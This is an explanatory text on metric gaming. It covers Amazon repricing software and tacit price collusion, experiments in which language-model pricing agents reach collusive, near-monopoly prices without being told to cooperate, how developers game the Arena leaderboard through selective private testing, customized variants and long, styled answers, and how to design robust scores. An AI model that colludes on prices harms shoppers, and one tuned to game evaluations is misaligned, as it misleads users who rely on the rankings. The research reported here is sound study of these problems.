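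Labeling AI tracks and excluding them from recommendations both depend on the detector. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If 90,000 of each arrived every day, about 180 AI tracks would go undetected and fewer than 9 human tracks would be wrongly excluded. To reduce errors, Deezer labels albums instead of single tracks. The detector works by detecting inaudible traces that each music generator leaves in its output. Deezer says the detector has become better at recognizing generators it was not trained on, but a new generator could still raise the error rate, as an updated website builder did for He and Govindan's text detector.

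## Pricing algorithms competing for Amazon's Buy Box

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, the site puts all their offers on one page. The *Buy Box* is the part of that page with the add-to-cart button. One seller holds it at a time, and most shoppers buy from that seller without looking at the other offers. Amazon awards it largely on price, though a seller with more reviews can sometimes keep it when a rival is a cent cheaper. Musolff (2026) shows in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion* that a seller can lose more than half of its demand if a rival cuts its price by 1%.

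Shoppers can take the Buy Box as a sign that no other seller is cheaper and that the price is low. In most of the earlier cases, gaming made the winner a worse choice. Here the winner is still the cheapest seller, but its price may no longer be low. Sellers compete for the Buy Box by cutting prices, which is what shoppers want, so the harm comes when sellers stop competing. The ten websites could have agreed not to game the ranking without hurting their visitors, but sellers who agree not to cut prices gain at their customers' expense.

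### Software that reacts to rivals' prices

Repricing software changes a seller's prices automatically when rivals change theirs, or when the seller wins or loses the Buy Box. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, found 185 of these programs from 130 companies, some costing as little as a few dozen euros a month. They cite an estimate by Chen, Mislove and Wilson that software set roughly 30% of prices on Amazon's US marketplace in 2015.

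Some repricers learn by experimenting with prices. Others follow fixed rules that the seller chooses, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by one cent until the price reaches a minimum. The seller also chooses whether the program then stays at the minimum or *resets*, meaning it jumps back to a high price.

An undercutting program follows its rival's price up as well as down, so a seller that resets to a higher price can bring its rival's price up too. Suppose two sellers have pushed each other down to $10, and one resets to $20. If no one else is cheaper, the other's program can raise its price to $19.99 and still win the Buy Box. Both sellers then start undercutting each other again from a much higher price.

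Companies that sell repricers advertise this use. Musolff describes a feature of the repricer Informed that raises prices to the maximum during the hours with the fewest past sales, "in order to help drive prices up". A rule from another company, Seller Snap, can raise the price to its maximum for 20 minutes every three hours.

Calzolari and Hanspach relied on the companies' own descriptions, which may exaggerate how sophisticated the software is. In a doctoral thesis, Bramante tested commercial repricers on an online marketplace and found that they were often less sophisticated than expected. But even simple programs could behave collusively under some market conditions.

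### Prices after sellers adopt repricing

Musolff used data from a repricing company to compare prices before and after sellers turned on its software, mostly in 2019 and early 2020. Sellers who started using a repricer cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. The table shows how the effect changed over time for about 27,000 offers. It converts the study's logarithmic estimates to ordinary percentages, which makes the price drops slightly smaller than the figures above.

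| Time since activation | Seller's own price | Lowest price on the market | Seller's share of time in the Buy Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | −6.9% | +0.1% | +5.7 points |
| 5 days | −8.8% | −1.5% | +9.9 points |
| 15 days | −11.9% | −4.5% | +11.3 points |
| 30 days | −13.7% | −6.3% | +9.5 points |
| 60 days | −15.4% | −9.2% | +9.1 points |

The sellers' prices had barely moved in the two weeks before they activated the software, which suggests that the software caused the later drop in their prices. Before activation, they had held the Buy Box 26% of the time. At first they took it from rivals more often without lowering the market price. The market price fell over the following weeks, but the sellers kept most of their extra time in the Buy Box.

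It is less clear whether they made more money. Musolff had sales and cost data for only 4,035 offers, and sales and profits on those seemed, if anything, to fall. The sellers who made these offers were unusual, since they reported their costs to the repricing company, and their prices fell much less than average.

Resetting had the opposite effect on prices. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted it. The resetting seller's highest daily price rose by about 13% immediately, but rivals' highest prices had hardly changed after a month and were about 8% higher after three. When Musolff included more crowded markets, the effect on rivals' prices and market prices was weaker and less certain.

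A market that experienced both average effects, a 9.67% fall and an 11.4% rise, would end up with almost the same price as before. But the two estimates come from different sets of offers, so they do not show that this happened in any particular market.

Repeated cycles of undercutting and resetting were also rare, even though Musolff looked only at products with at least one seller using a repricer. Products had exactly one cycling offer 1.49% of the time. This figure is probably too low, because Musolff counted only runs of at least four cycles in a row, each with at least seven price cuts.

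Counting price cycles would also miss sellers who match each other's prices. Two such sellers could quickly settle at the monopoly price and stay there. Musolff points out that their steady prices would look like competitive ones to anyone who did not know the sellers' costs.

### Why a mixture of strategies raises prices

Musolff uses a mathematical model to explain how undercutting and resetting could coexist. Two sellers of the same product each choose one of these strategies. If both undercut, the price falls to cost. The same happens if both reset, because either seller could take every sale by holding its price just below the point at which the other resets. If one undercuts and the other resets, the price cycles and averages about what a monopolist would charge.

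If sellers meet in random pairs, the average price across all pairs is

cost + 2*s*(1 − *s*) × (monopoly price − cost),

where *s* is the share of sellers who undercut and 2*s*(1 − *s*) is the chance that the two sellers in a pair use different strategies. Suppose a product costs $10 and a monopolist would charge $20. If everyone undercuts, the average price is $10. If one seller in ten resets, it is $11.80, and if half do, it is $15.

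In this model, shoppers are best off when every seller uses the same strategy. Universal adoption usually cancelled the competitors' gains in the earlier cases, but here it also passes those gains on to shoppers. The model predicts that the market will settle on a mixture of resetters and undercutters, because each strategy is profitable when the other is common.

Looking only at pairs of sellers is an important simplification. If several sellers undercut, they keep reacting to one another's low prices and do not follow a rival that resets its price to a higher level. This fits the weaker effects Musolff found in markets with many sellers.

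### A market with two sellers

In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built a small version of the Buy Box to see which pricing rules people would choose. Two sellers with no costs set whole-number prices from 2 to 10. In each of 50 periods, the seller with the lower price makes a single sale at that price, and a coin toss decides ties. After the first period, the sellers take turns changing their prices.

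Before the game began, participants chose a starting price and two rules that would then set their prices automatically, one for after winning the Buy Box and one for after losing it.

If both sellers start at 10 and always undercut by 1, the price drops to 2 by the ninth period and stays there. Each seller then makes half the sales and earns an average of 1 per period. Over the whole game, each averages 1.36 per period because early prices were higher. If they match each other's price instead, they share the sales at 10 and earn an average of 5 per period.

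Matching also makes undercutting unprofitable over many periods. A seller who drops from 10 to 9 earns 9 in that period, 4 more than usual. The rival then matches the lower price, and each averages 4.5 from then on, 0.5 less than before. This loss cancels the gain after eight periods and leaves the undercutter worse off if sales continue beyond that. *Tacit collusion* means keeping prices high without an agreement, usually because each seller expects rivals to respond to a price cut.

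Two sellers who match each other at 10 are in equilibrium, as are two who always charge 2, and every price in between is also possible in equilibrium, so the theory does not predict which price will emerge. It also assumes that sellers cannot change their rules during a game, because a seller who could would gain by undercutting in the last period.

### Warnings, AI advice and preset strategies

The researchers ran the experiment in December 2025 with 483 pairs of people, and each person played the same opponent in all five games. Six versions of the screen copied features of commercial repricers. A warning said that aggressive price cuts could start "a race to the bottom" and suggested ways to keep prices high.

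| What both sellers saw | Average market price | Rules that matched the rival's price |
|---|---|---|
| Basic screen | 3.43 | 8.1% |
| Neutral AI adviser | 3.52 | 6.5% |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 12.4% |
| Warning and an AI adviser that favored stable prices | 4.15 | 6.5% |
| Warning and a menu of three preset strategies | 4.26 | 23.3% |
| Warning and one-click matching from a price of 10 | 5.28 | 40.0% |

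Even with the basic screen, prices were well above the competitive level of 2. The neutral AI adviser made no significant difference. An adviser instructed to promote stable prices also didn't add anything to the effect of the written warning, perhaps because 35% of the people with access to it never sent it a message.

The menu raised prices compared with the basic screen, but not significantly more than the warning alone did, because one of its options was to undercut. Another option was to undercut and then reset, which 30% of the chosen rules did. People rarely came up with that strategy themselves, so Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that the cycles on Amazon may exist only because repricing companies promote them.

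Sellers in the same pair saw the same screen, which could have helped them coordinate. To test the warnings without a shared screen, the researchers played everyone's rules from the first game against rules from people with the basic screen. Each kind of warning still raised the average price, by 0.30 to 0.63 above the 3.23 that basic rules produced against each other. These increases were a third to a half of the original effect, so one seller's software can raise prices even if its rival uses a different product.

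The companies that provide the software may benefit from higher prices. A repricing company keeps its clients by making them more profitable, and a marketplace that takes a commission earns more when prices rise, as long as sales don't fall. In the experiment, sales could not fall because the customer bought one unit at any price up to 10. Real customers might leave, which would make high prices less attractive to sellers.

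### Language models that choose the pricing rules

Hillenbrand and colleagues also had pairs of language models play the game, told to maximize their own profit. Llama 3.3, the model behind the AI adviser, produced lower prices than people with the basic screen. GLM-5 in reasoning mode, where a model works through a problem at length before answering, produced the highest prices of any group, human or AI. Reasoning models mostly started with high prices and matched their rivals' prices, while the other models undercut more often.

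In a test that mixed five versions of three models, the average price was 3.55, about the same as for people with the basic screen. When both sellers used reasoning, the average was 5.20, close to the 5.28 that people reached with one-click matching. The remaining pairs therefore averaged about 3.1, so one seller without reasoning was often enough to keep prices low. The reasoning result comes from only 15 pairs, but its difference from the human price of 3.43 was statistically significant.

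Language models can also keep prices high when they choose a new price every period instead of fixing a rule in advance. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 periods. They told each copy to maximize long-term profit but did not mention cooperation or say that the rival was a computer. The models saw both sellers' past prices and had no other way to communicate.

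Unlike on Amazon, the two products differed slightly, so the cheaper seller did not take every sale. Given the experiment's costs and demand, competing sellers who ignored how their rivals would respond in later periods would charge about 47% above cost. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 92% above cost and earn about 50% more profit than the competing sellers combined. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level.

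The wording of the instructions affected prices. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, with profits close to a monopolist's.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. With the first version, it showed more concern about starting a price war and put more emphasis on maintaining prices. The models also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, then gradually raising them again. A seller might therefore collude unintentionally by giving its software an ordinary instruction.

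### How realistic the experiments are

Nearly all of this research studies markets with only two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, both in theory and in experiments with people. Musolff's field data are consistent with this, since resetting worked best where there were few serious competitors.

Real sellers also differ more than two copies of GPT-4 do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to maintain when one seller is less patient than the other, because the impatient one has more to gain from undercutting now. Fish and colleagues report that their result held when they varied demand and had the models compete with other pricing algorithms. The low prices in most of Hillenbrand and colleagues' mixed pairs suggest that differences between models can still matter.

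How a seller uses a language model may matter as much as which model it chooses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller takes every sale, much as in the Buy Box. Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high. When models instead received summaries and updated a range of possible prices only every 25 or 50 periods, prices moved toward the competitive level if the models faced copies of themselves. Calling a language model for every price change is expensive, so sellers of cheap products may prefer the second approach.

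Older, conventional pricing algorithms usually compete harder. Bichler and colleagues tested 28 pairings of them, and 25 ended up near the competitive price. But pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 periods to get there. At one price change an hour, that would be 68 years, so these pairs might never reach the competitive price in a real market.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German gas stations with one nearby competitor. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did, so a test with a single adopter would have missed the harm.

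Other evidence suggests that shoppers can benefit. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports on research by Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman using data from nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon. Prices fell in categories where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered few options. Sellers on Amazon also pay for advertising. If their algorithms learn to bid less for it, their costs fall and they can charge less even without competing harder on price.

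Fisher (2025) argues that when pricing algorithms do lower prices, the reductions are short-lived. Musolff's results on price resetting support this for small markets, but price cycles are rare, so the claim is hard to apply to Amazon as a whole.

### What competition law prohibits

US and EU competition law both prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices, but neither prohibits parallel prices on their own. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Under both laws, a seller may watch its rivals' prices and respond independently, even if everyone ends up charging more. Tacit collusion by separate algorithms is therefore generally legal, unless there is evidence that the sellers coordinated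 in some other way.

Sellers who agree to fix prices can be held liable even if they use software to do it. Calzolari and Hanspach describe how American and British authorities acted in 2015 and 2016 against online poster sellers who had used repricing software to fix prices. In a Lithuanian case, an online booking system told travel agents that it would limit their discounts to 3%. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that courts could presume that agents who knew of the message had taken part in collusion, unless they distanced themselves from it.

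Competitors who share one pricing program are a harder case. In a 2024 legal brief that Fish and colleagues quote, the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice argued that competitors act together if they jointly hand key pricing decisions to a common algorithm. However, in August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a lawsuit against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. A California law on shared pricing algorithms, in effect since January 2026, applies only if there is an agreement to restrain trade or if someone coerces a business into using the recommended price.

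The Department of Justice also sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, alleging that one feature passed on recommended increases in full but softened decreases. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would allow the feature only if it treats increases and decreases alike and lets users adjust it. Hillenbrand and colleagues think this standard may be too narrow, because the warnings and preset strategies in their experiment raised prices without favoring increases over decreases.

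The Sling, a publication on competition policy, notes that Amazon repricers do not obviously share confidential information among competitors, which was a central concern in both RealPage and *Gibson*. But the companies that sell repricers openly promise to avoid price wars.

The FTC has also brought an antitrust case against Amazon. According to UCLA Anderson Review, one of the FTC's allegations is based on the idea that a dominant company raises prices first and others follow. A working paper by Eunsun Kim found instead that Amazon was more likely to raise its price after a rival had. Independently following a rival's increase would not be an agreement either.

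A ban on tacit collusion would miss some of the harm. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that one company with a better algorithm can raise prices for everyone without collusion. Such a ban would also be hard to enforce against language models. Fish and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes to a model's instructions could raise prices, so regulators could not rely on prohibiting certain phrases. Bichler and colleagues add that checking the instructions and the model would not be enough, because prices also depended on what data the model received and how often it could change its prices.

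## AI developers competing on the same model leaderboards

Companies that build language models also compete for scores, by changing the models themselves. People use models for so many purposes that it is hard to tell which one is most useful, so many people in the media and the AI industry look at a public leaderboard now called Arena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena.

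### How votes become a score

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Simply counting wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that sports statisticians also use. It finds the scores that best explain all the votes at once, where

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

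A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 15-point lead should win 52%. The score is a positional metric because only the differences between scores matter, so adding 50 points to every model's score would not change the expected vote shares.

Visitors ask different questions and like different answers, so every score contains some luck. For evenly matched models, the standard error in points is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, which gives a standard error of about 11 points. At 3,000 votes, it falls to about 6.

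First place on a leaderboard brings publicity, so developers compete for it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google, OpenAI and then Google again took the lead within one week in November 2024. They add that a clear lead can also decide which of several candidate models a company releases.

Developers also pay Arena for detailed evaluations of their models. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. Arena therefore earns money from companies it ranks, which is a potential conflict of interest. The service began in September 2025, after the period Singh and colleagues studied.

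### Testing in private and publishing the best

In April 2025, Meta entered the LMArena leaderboard with a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. LMArena also added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before Llama 4's release. Google had 10 private variants between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none. Developers could see how each variant scored and did not have to publish the results. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

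Private testing can raise a score even if the model variants are equally good, which is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose a developer tests ten variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. Some variants will score too high by luck and others too low, and the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

| Equally good variants tested | Average gain from publishing the best | Chance of outranking an equally good rival that tests one |
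|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.6 points | 67% |
| 3 | 8.5 points | 75% |
| 10 | 15.4 points | 91% |
| 27 | 20.0 points | 96% |

The harm in this example comes from unequal testing. If every developer tested ten variants, all scores would rise by the same 15 points on average, and nobody would gain an advantage. The ranking would also become more accurate, because the highest of ten scores varies less from luck than a single score (by 5.9 points instead of 10).

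Model variants differ in quality, so private testing also helps developers find better models. If the variants' true scores and the luck in measuring them each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten variants will beat the average by about 22 points, with half of that lead due to luck.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. As LMArena pointed out, the 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the range of chance, but a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from that variation.

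### Unequal access to the votes and prompts

Developers also collect data through private variants. Those that host their own models see every prompt Arena visitors send to those models, while developers that rely on a third-party host could often request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from either company appeared in 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

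This data is useful because visitors repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

To estimate how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose between the version's answer and that of Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

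| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the source of the paper's claim of a 112% gain, while knowledge did not improve.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and is not the Arena leaderboard. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that correlation describes existing models and might not hold for one trained on this kind of data. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) also found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety or instruction following. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train for Arena-style tests, but it does not reliably show how many points the developer would gain on Arena.

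### LMArena's reply and the new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also disputes the size of the selection effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. These figures can't both be right for the same spread of scores, because testing more variants should increase the gain. LMArena says that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and that its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The rough formula for the standard error gives a similar figure, 14 points. Selection among equally good variants therefore probably raises a model by a few places, but it cannot put a mediocre model first.

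LMArena also denied favoring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as its systems could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It disputed an estimate that open models received only 8.8% of the data, because the estimate left out models such as Llama, which anyone can download but which are not fully open. Singh and colleagues' paper lists those models separately, at 29.7%. Together the two groups received 38.5%, close to LMArena's own figure of 40.9%.

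Arena has since changed several rules, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to frequent comparisons, so that models shown often don't dominate the calculation. It also limited how many votes on the same prompt could count. In September 2025 it began excluding people with statistically unusual voting patterns. If a developer tests a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version.

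The benefit of that label depends on whether Arena keeps counting the earlier votes. If Arena combined 1,000 earlier votes with 1,000 new ones, the 15-point gain from choosing the best of ten variants would fall to about 8 points. If it used only new votes, the gain would disappear. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, don't specify which method it uses.

Those rules also address what Meta did. A developer that wants a score before its model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. But developers may still test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every result and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time.

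### Long answers and attractive formatting

A developer can also gain votes by changing how its model presents answers. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* found a preference for answers with lists, bold text, links and emojis, and reported that models can exploit this preference to rise on Arena.

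LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction called *style control*. It adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

log-odds that A beats B = A's strength − B's strength + *γ* × difference in style.

The calculation uses the votes to estimate the effect of style, *γ* (gamma), and the models' strengths at the same time. The difference in length is A's length minus B's, divided by their sum. A gap of 20 words is therefore much larger on this measure between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

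Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for lists, headings and bold text. Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer by this measure would win about 56% of the votes, equivalent to a 43-point lead. That is more than twice the gain from choosing the best of 27 equally good variants.

Style control changed the ranking considerably, though the top model stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had shared sixth place and moved to fourth, eleventh and eighteenth, respectively.

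Style control assumes that strength and style have separate effects, but, as LMSYS acknowledges, a longer answer may win because it explains more. A model that writes at length for good reasons could therefore lose credit it deserves. The method also corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. In May 2026, Arena found and corrected two other biases in votes from a new type of comparison. One favored the answer on the left, and the other favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

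### When competition makes models similar

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examines how developers can gain points without building better models. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, ask what competition does to the models' abilities. In their mathematical model, each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and writing, and tries to beat its rivals:

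payoff = average over rivals of [sum over capabilities of (weight × chance of beating that rival)] − cost of investment.

The weight is how much a capability counts in the evaluation. A model's chance of beating a rival depends on the difference between their abilities, as on Arena.

If developers are equally good at turning investment into each capability, there is an equilibrium in which they all build models with the same strengths. Small differences between developers lead to small differences between models, as long as the equilibrium is stable. Larger differences can lead developers to specialize. In one example, two developers compete on a leaderboard where coding and writing each count for half the score. One developer gets four times as much coding ability from the same investment, and the other has the same advantage in writing, so each invests only in what it does best.

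In that equilibrium, each developer wins two thirds of the comparisons in its own specialty and one third in the other's. Each therefore wins half overall, as it would have if neither had invested. Their efforts cancel out in the score, as the ten websites' did, but users get a better coding model and a better writing model.

Developers with different methods can also end up with similar models. In another example, two developers invest in different things, but both produce models that are much better at the second capability, which counts for 65% of the evaluation, than at the first. A leaderboard's owner could therefore influence what developers build by changing how much each capability counts.

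### A crowded top and lasting strengths

Raman and colleagues compared these predictions with Arena scores for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026, across eight categories of prompt, including coding, math and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the score gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times.

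Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. Across 106 releases by 12 developers, a developer's next leading model gained an estimated 4.8 more points in a category for each additional 10 points by which the developer had trailed its best rival there. Luck would produce some of this pattern, because a model that scored too low by chance leaves more room for its successor to improve. This effect was only about 1 point per 10 when measured by splitting a sample of votes in half at random.

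Differences between developers have persisted despite this catching up. To isolate each developer's relative strengths, the researchers removed its overall strength and each category's overall difficulty from the scores. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter, whereas almost none would have if each result had been a coin toss. The quarters are not fully independent, though, since a developer's best model can stay the same for more than one. Anthropic's models were consistently weaker in the English category than their other results would predict, and Cohere's were stronger in creative writing.

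The researchers also found that, on average, any two developers' relative strengths were nearly unrelated. This is weak evidence against growing similarity, because subtracting each category's average removes whatever all developers have in common. The size of the remaining differences is more informative. These differences grew at first and then shrank, so developers still have distinct strengths but have recently become less specialized.

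Use has also spread out among developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The "effective number" of developers, meaning the number of equally popular developers that would produce the same concentration of use, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Customers still prefer models near the top of Arena's leaderboard, and those within 150 points of the leader processed 70% of the text. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and its data don't show whether customers followed the leaderboard or found for themselves that the same models were useful.

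### Separating improvement from gaming

Competing on the same leaderboard can lead developers to build better models as well as to game the score, and votes alone cannot distinguish the two. In Raman and colleagues' mathematical model, all investment produces real ability, so gaming cannot occur. They use Arena scores to measure both a developer's weakness and its later improvement. A company that made its coding model better at Arena's coding prompts but no better at other coding would therefore appear to have caught up.

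The simplest kind of gaming, a change such as a friendlier tone that wins equally more votes on every subject, cannot fully explain the pattern. Such a change would raise all categories together, but the catch-up effect became stronger when the researchers removed any gain that a release made across all categories. Developers must therefore have improved specifically where they were weak, though they could have done so by training on Arena's prompts in those categories.

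Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of quality that developers have not been optimizing and that does not depend on the same votes. Singh and colleagues used MMLU as a separate measure in their training experiment and found that the gain on ArenaHard did not extend to academic knowledge. But MMLU does not test whether a model gives helpful answers in conversation. The model trained on Arena data may have improved at that, so part of its gain could have been real.

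This question matters more when a leaderboard is crowded. The gap between first and tenth place is now less than half its former size, so a 15-point gain from luck or style can move a model past about twice as many rivals as before.

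## Designing a score that withstands many optimizers

A metric owner can respond to gaming by relying less on the score, changing what a high rank earns, hiding the formula, making gaming harder, or checking the score against independent evidence. Most of these proposals come from mathematical models, and researchers have tested only a few in experiments. Each proposal has drawbacks, which often affect honest competitors.

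### Relying less on a score that people can game

Frankel and Kartik recommend giving a manipulable score less weight than its current accuracy would justify. Suppose a search engine predicts the quality of pages by multiplying a score by a weight, β. Site owners game in proportion to β, because a high score is worth more when more depends on it. With averages subtracted,

score = quality + β × gaming ability

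prediction = β × score.

Quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. The average squared error of the prediction is then

error = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from understating real differences in quality, and the second is the error from gaming.

| Weight on the score | Error from understating quality | Error from gaming | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
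| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (committed to in advance) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (reacts to current gaming) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 (full weight) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Trusting the score completely is as bad as ignoring it. If an engine started by giving the score full weight, owners would game it until the data justified a weight of only 0.5. At that weight, owners would game less and the score would become more reliable, so the engine would raise the weight to 0.8. It would then lower the weight to 0.61 and, after more adjustments, settle at 0.68, which is the right weight for the amount of gaming it causes.

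A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the scores the engine receives, so lowering it slightly adds almost no error from misused information. But the lower weight leads every owner to game less, which improves the scores. The total error keeps falling until the weight reaches 0.59.

That commitment is hard to keep because it looks like a mistake. Once owners have adapted to a weight of 0.59, their scores would justify raising it to 0.74, which would immediately cut the error to 0.26. The error would then rise to 0.37 as owners noticed the change and gamed more, but engineers who test each change on existing data would see only the improvement.

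The owner of a metric also has to be large enough to influence how much people game it. If one bank among many underused credit scores, borrowers would still game them for the other banks, and the cautious bank would make worse loans. Google and Amazon have more influence over the websites and sellers that depend on them.

In this example, commitment reduces the error by only 9%. The benefit can be far greater when the worst actors are the most eager to game the score, as seems true of fake reviews on Amazon. In the most extreme version of the model, committing to a weight instead of setting it reactively turns an almost useless score into an almost perfect one. But a higher weight may be better if the owner wants to encourage the effort that raises the score, as a school might want students to study.

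When a score combines several signals, its owner can shift weight toward those that are harder to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a credit score could rely more on the length of a person's credit history and less on how much of their available credit they use, if the history is harder to change.

### Coarser or partly random rankings

Another approach is to make small differences in rank matter less. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) models a school with a fixed number of places. Applicants differ in skill, and each can raise their score through effort they would rather avoid. In equilibrium, this effort doesn't change anyone's chance of admission, just as it didn't change the ten websites' shares. The school still affects how hard applicants work through the chance of admission it assigns to each rank.

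Suppose 100 people apply for 20 places. The school can admit the top 20, or it can hold a lottery among the top 40 that gives each a 50% chance. The table applies the paper's results to the paper's example functions, in which nobody scores anything without effort.

| Rule | Cost of effort, as a share of the value of the places | Average score of those admitted | Average score of all applicants | Average skill percentile of those admitted |
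|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the top 20 | 65% | 1.60 | 0.32 | 90 |
| Lottery among the top 40 | 39% | 1.01 | 0.40 | 80 |
| Lottery among everyone | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The lottery among the top 40 saves applicants much of their effort and raises the whole group's average score, because more people have a reason to try. But the school admits students who are less skilled and score lower. If the effort were pure gaming, the lower scores wouldn't matter, and the school's only loss would be the drop in its students' skill from the 90th to the 80th percentile.

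Among rules with a single cutoff, strict admission is always best for the school. But with three levels of admission chance, some randomness can benefit both the school and the applicants. This can happen when a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest, because a higher tier gives those few a reason to compete with one another.

Randomness also helps people who have to work harder for the same score. Liu and colleagues compare two equally skilled groups, one of which gets a higher score from the same effort because it has better resources. A lottery among all applicants gives the disadvantaged group more places than any rule with one cutoff. In search, the disadvantaged group might be small sites with good pages but no budget for optimization.

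Every cutoff still attracts effort. Under strict admission, the person at the cutoff puts in effort equal to the value of the place. The lottery only halves that effort, so tiers can recreate the problem that Nguyen found with bonuses for perfect ratings. Randomness also has a downside for users, since a search engine that shuffles its top results will sometimes put a worse page first.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

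A metric owner that expects gaming can raise the standard to compensate. Suppose a platform promotes accounts that score at least 50, and agents will inflate their accounts' scores by up to 10 points to get promoted. Accounts that start at 40 or above will qualify. If the platform raises the standard to 60, only accounts that start at 50 or above will qualify, as the platform intended.

An account that starts at 52 used to qualify without gaming but now has to add 8 points. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the *social burden* as the average cost that deserving people must bear to be accepted. For a broad class of costs, they prove that any rule more accurate than the original standard also imposes a higher burden, including the most accurate rule, which works by making some honest people game their scores.

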